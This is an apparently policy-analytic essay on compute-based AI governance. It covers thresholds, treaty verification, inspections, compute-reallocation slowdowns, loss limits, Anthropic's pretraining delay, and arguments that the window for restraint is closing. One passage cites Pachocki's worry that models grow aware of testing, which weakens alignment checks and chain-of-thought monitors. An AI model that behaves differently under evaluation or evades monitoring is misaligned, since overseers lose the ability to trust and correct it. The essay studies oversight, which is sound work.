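Capability tests more directly address the weakness of compute as a measure. European law already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the threshold, and Bommasani suggests rules that combine compute with evaluation results. A test would have shown that o1-mini and R1 were unusually capable. But a model can't be fully evaluated before it exists, and experts disagree about which evaluations are good enough. Benchmarks also become outdated, sometimes faster than compute thresholds. The two measures are most useful in sequence, with expected compute giving early notice and tests replacing it as soon as the model can be tested.

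Europe and California count post-training compute toward their thresholds, which helps when developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This would not have captured R1, whose combined pretraining and post-training compute was still well below either threshold. Nor does it account for research that makes the same compute more productive. New York's original distillation clause addressed a different gap by covering some models that gain abilities from a much larger one.

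Regulators could also cover developers instead of individual models. A company that had once trained a model above the threshold, or that spent enough on R&D compute, would have duties for everything it built. OpenAI's small reasoning models would have fallen under such a rule because of GPT-4. The rule would also cover unreleased models and the research compute that is left out when only the final training run is counted. Company-wide spending is also harder to adjust than the size of one training run.

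California's law uses a revenue test to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but it applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue also measures past sales, so a well-funded company with a powerful model and no products would have only the lighter duties. Neither test would have covered DeepSeek when it released R1. A test based on R&D compute would come closer to measuring a developer's ability to make progress, but regulators would need records that most companies now keep private.

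## Proposals for treaties and slowdowns that rest on compute

Existing laws mostly require developers of large models to disclose information and manage risks. Some proposals would limit AI development itself, through a treaty between countries or through rules that slow down the leading companies. Most of these proposals rely on measuring compute, but for different purposes. A cap on training runs works only if compute is a good guide to what a model can do, whereas an agreement to declare large runs uses compute mainly to show that a run is taking place.

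### How a compute treaty would work

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes an early detailed design for letting countries check that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer would keep records of the run, detailed enough for inspectors to confirm that the snapshots came from the declared run. Regulators would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

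Later designs add more kinds of monitoring but keep this outline. Countries would start by declaring their AI chips and opening large sites to inspection. Developers would need permission for training runs above a certain size and could not exceed a second, higher limit. Inspectors would check the declared work by methods such as metering power and rerunning sample jobs. Other officials would track new chips from the fab to a monitored site, while intelligence agencies looked for undeclared sites.

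Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 and found a lot of overlap. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. Only three include inspections of fabs, and only two would limit how many chips the fabs make.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect such measures to work for declared chips and for new ones. If monitoring left inspectors unsure about a site, the operator could turn its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Tracking every new chip would also make hidden sites less of a problem, because the hidden stock could not grow after the treaty began. The scheme is weakest at finding chips that are already hidden, because satellites can miss smaller sites. The comparison considers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement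 or what would happen after someone caught a violation.

### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000

Four of the eight proposals would cap training compute. The strictest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current applications. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

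| Proposal | Cap on a training run (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring starts at (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain the range, but much of it probably comes from the proposals' different aims. When these proposals came out in 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every existing model but stopped developers from going much further, which suits a plan aimed mainly at superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to that cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the frontier, would have ruled out both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. It makes sense only for a treaty meant to stop the development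 of new frontier models.

A low cap also leaves a margin for algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. At sixfold a year, it could do what takes 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their cap with restrictions on research. Of the four proposals, only theirs also sets a numerical cap on post-training, at 10²³ FLOP.

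A low cap requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. At 40% utilization, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000 H100s, which would be hard to overlook, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 290. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the same utilization, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

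A limit on computing speed can be stricter than the cap on total compute that accompanies it. A training run held to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, would do only 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. At Aguirre's limit, a run would reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months. The two proposals have the same cap on total compute, but in practice one could allow runs ten times as large as the other.

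### Declaring large runs instead of capping them

A treaty could also require countries to announce large training runs without limiting their size. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, outlines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

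Checking either a cap or a warning agreement means measuring compute, but a cap needs compute to track capability more closely. It assumes that models below the threshold are safe enough to allow, and that stopping those above it does more good than harm. A warning agreement only needs most of the large projects a rival would want to know about to be above the threshold, so compute has to track activity closely but capability only loosely.

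Earlier models show how a cap and a warning agreement differ. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could have trained DeepSeek-R1 without breaking either agreement. If R1 had been dangerous, a cap would have failed at its main purpose. A warning agreement would also have missed it, but the rival would have been no worse informed than without a treaty, unless it took the lack of a declaration as reassurance. GPT-4.5 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and turned out to be a modest advance. A cap would have prohibited it, while a warning agreement would only have caused some unnecessary worry.

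A warning agreement would be more useful if it also covered what the models can do. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centers and updates on the capabilities of their internal models. The capability updates would help reveal advances that take little extra compute, but they are much harder to check than the locations.

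Both countries would also need a reason to take part. The article in War on the Rocks argues that a warning agreement is most plausible if both expect to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead will become permanent, and an emergency response to a surprise would be worse than giving up secrecy. A country that expected a lead to give it lasting dominance would gain little by announcing its progress. That belief also makes a race dangerous, so the leader might be least interested in the agreement when its rival most needed it.

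### What the nuclear test-ban talks suggest about inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required such visits.

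According to the War on the Rocks article, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not a calculation of how many visits would catch a cheater. Inspectors could confirm that a tremor was natural, but they could also spy. Better sensors reduced the uncertainty but did not remove this conflict.

Inspecting AI data centers could also expose military and commercial secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job consists of. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a company organizes its most valuable process. Even simple reports, collected over time, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them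 with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI. Monitoring tools that are better at detecting forbidden training may therefore also reveal more secrets, which would make countries less willing to accept them.

The proposed remedy is to design the monitoring so that it reveals only whether the inspected country is complying, and so that the country can check what the inspectors collected and kept. According to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Most methods for checking declared work are still design proposals or have been tested on only one or a few chips, so there is little evidence either way.

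Barnett points to a more encouraging precedent, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders might accept similar checks on AI if they saw them as necessary to avoid a catastrophic race. The comparison is weakened by the fact that missile silos are fixed, distinctive and separate from the rest of the economy. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast them with biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A data center is large and fixed like a silo, but inspectors inside would find equipment that, like the tank, can serve harmless or dangerous purposes.

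### Slowing progress by moving compute to other work

A treaty on large training runs would leave out most of what companies spend on R&D compute. To address this gap, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes slowing AI by limiting the share of a company's chips used to make AI more capable. The company could keep its chips and use them to serve more customers or do more safety research.

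Each company would start with a log of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours. Every entry would record the type of chip and the time, with further details that depended on the kind of work:

- For research and development, the log would name the person responsible, the code and the data. It would also link to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs or agents that the job started.
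- For work for customers, it would give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the results. It would include the conversation itself unless the customer had an agreement that the company would not store it.
- For the company's own use of its models, it would have similar details and links to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- For safety monitoring, it would show which work the monitor was checking.

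The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities work would include experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and using AI to help with any of these. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to classify. They think the exact definition matters less than making sure that no work classified as non-capabilities greatly helps capabilities.

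The company would publish the totals about every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that readers could judge whether the company had labeled them fairly. A third-party auditor would check the report, which would list any unresolved discrepancies and include an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen want false statements to carry legal liability, ideally by making the figures part of companies' financial disclosures.

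Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is secure enough to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, or employees could mislead them. A company could also do research on unlogged outside chips, or describe capabilities work as something else. The last two could happen without a plan to deceive, because staff would have an incentive to interpret borderline cases in the company's favor. Dean and Larsen expect additional auditing to limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

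If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could actually be using 26%. That would still be a large cut from 66%, but an error of that size would be a serious problem for a ban on large training runs, since OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra probably cost only 1–2% of its 2026 compute budget. The method is better suited to slowing research as a whole than to ruling out a particular training run.

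Growth in total compute would also erode a limit based on shares. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's total compute grew threefold a year, capabilities compute would return to its old level in about 13 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a fixed cap on total R&D compute. It argues that six-month pauses in training and bans on new data centers have significant downsides and would not be attractive on their own.

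The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an earlier and simpler option, in which the government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause. That would be easier to check than a division between two kinds of research, but it would stop safety experiments that need training. Because companies use inference to generate training data and run research agents, the rule would have to specify who the inference was for.

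A common objection to such plans is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It predicts that a limit on American compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports this for training compute. Scores rise 9 points for each tenfold increase, so a cut by a factor of 3.3 would lower the score by about 5 points, or four months of progress at the recent pace. The full effect would be larger and would grow over time, because the plan would also slow research into better methods.

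### OpenAI's proposal for limits on pretraining loss

In the November post with OpenAI's loss figures, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on how well their pretrained models predict text. They would commit not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. After reaching the first milestone, developers would set another limit and milestone.

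Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the next range, a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70, before anyone uses one. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. He thinks AI could produce many new pretraining methods as early as 2027, too quickly for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

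The main advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that it would not become looser as pretraining methods improved, because it would apply to the result of pretraining rather than to one of the inputs. If a new algorithm let a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a loss limit would still stop the developer where a compute cap no longer would.

Loss doesn't reflect post-training or longer reasoning, so a developer could stop pretraining just above the loss limit and then put all its compute into reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposes combining loss with other measurements but doesn't specify them.

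A limit on loss would also be harder to verify than a limit on compute. Outsiders can estimate compute from chips and power, but to check a loss figure they need access to the model and a test that its developer hasn't trained on. A developer could also keep its measured loss above the limit by training on less text similar to the test. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI could reach a loss of 0.70 within months, leaving little time to settle these details.

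### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has already delayed a training run voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The announcement appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed legislation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

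Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real.

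A real delay could still have little effect on Anthropic's research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on LessWrong. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would be using its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A power meter at the data center might not show whether pretraining had stopped, because post-training and experiments would also keep the chips busy.

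The next day, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated the effect. Its modeling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The project's forecasting model simulates AI speeding up its own development. Research progress depends broadly on how much programming gets done, how well researchers choose experiments, and how much compute they have to run them. Progress makes training more efficient, which, together with more training compute, produces more capable AI. That AI then takes over more of the programming and the choice of experiments. The forecasters give each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, run the simulation many times, and report the median date at which AI reaches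 a given milestone. To estimate a policy's effect, they compare the dates with and without it.

Delaying one pretraining run interrupts only a small part of this loop, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes the postponed run 14–23% more efficient, and the chips can do other useful work in the meantime. The result would be quite different if the next pretrained model were essential for speeding up research. The result also depends on assumptions about how much experiments and better AI contribute, which nobody can measure precisely.

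The project estimates that waiting periods would cause much longer delays. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period when AI was taking over research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for which the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5–5 months. Those figures rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A waiting period has a bigger effect because it slows the feedback from each model to the next. Enforcing it also depends less on compute, since an inspector would have to know which model the researchers were using.

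Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to limit. Amodei would let the government block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland prefers caps on R&D compute, like those in Dean and Larsen's plan, partly because it would be hard to determine with today's science whether a model is safe enough. A compute cap doesn't require that judgment, but it restricts both safe and dangerous capabilities research.

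After earlier voluntary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just case-by-case decisions. Neither Anthropic's delay nor its 14-day rule is verifiable yet.

### Whether the time for compute limits is running out

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He starts from a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would limit training, monitor data centers, track new chips and restrict research. He lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty fail, of which he considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

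The argument relies on training a model taking far more hardware than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference on small clusters as well as control large data centers. They also couldn't confirm that a developer had deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous, since they could help build something worse.

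Continued algorithmic progress is also almost irreversible, because people can't unlearn a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep covering the same capability, a compute cap would have to fall tenfold about every two years at the low end and every seven months at the high end. Barnett therefore expects that a slowdown lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, which can advance with very little compute. Governments might have to interview researchers about their work, and even that would fail if AI systems were doing the research.

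The spread of chips is less permanent but still hard to reverse, and the number outside the large data centers is growing. For a treaty, the absolute number of chips outside monitored sites matters more than their share of the total, because even a small share of a growing stock could eventually be enough for a large training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten think chip production will stay trackable for longer than hidden sites, which partly answers this. Countries could lose the ability to find every existing chip and still control most new ones. This makes early tracking, one of Barnett's main recommendations, more valuable.

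Inference may be easier to control than Barnett's examples suggest. He notes that a model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time might need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Monitoring large clusters would not help with a dangerous model that a few chips could run.

Amodei objects to the plan's purpose. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not develop it first, and developers can build it safely. Someone who agrees with him may see little reason to preserve the option of a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI would exceed the harms, but still want governments to prepare. They favor steps that governments would have little reason to regret if the risks turned out to be small, including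 research on verification and better information about automated research. Much of what Barnett recommends now could fit that description, since he isn't asking for an immediate halt.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. This uncertainty makes his argument hard to test, because someone could always tell a government that its last chance was near. The argument is stronger when it refers to specific changes that governments can observe, such as a change in the number of chips outside large data centers, than when it refers to a general deadline.

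The closing window matters more or less depending on how long a slowdown must last. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to take part. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* envisions the United States and China together pausing frontier research for a couple of years. Today's relationship between compute and capability might hold well enough for a slowdown of a few months, but a cap that lasted several years would have to be lowered repeatedly.
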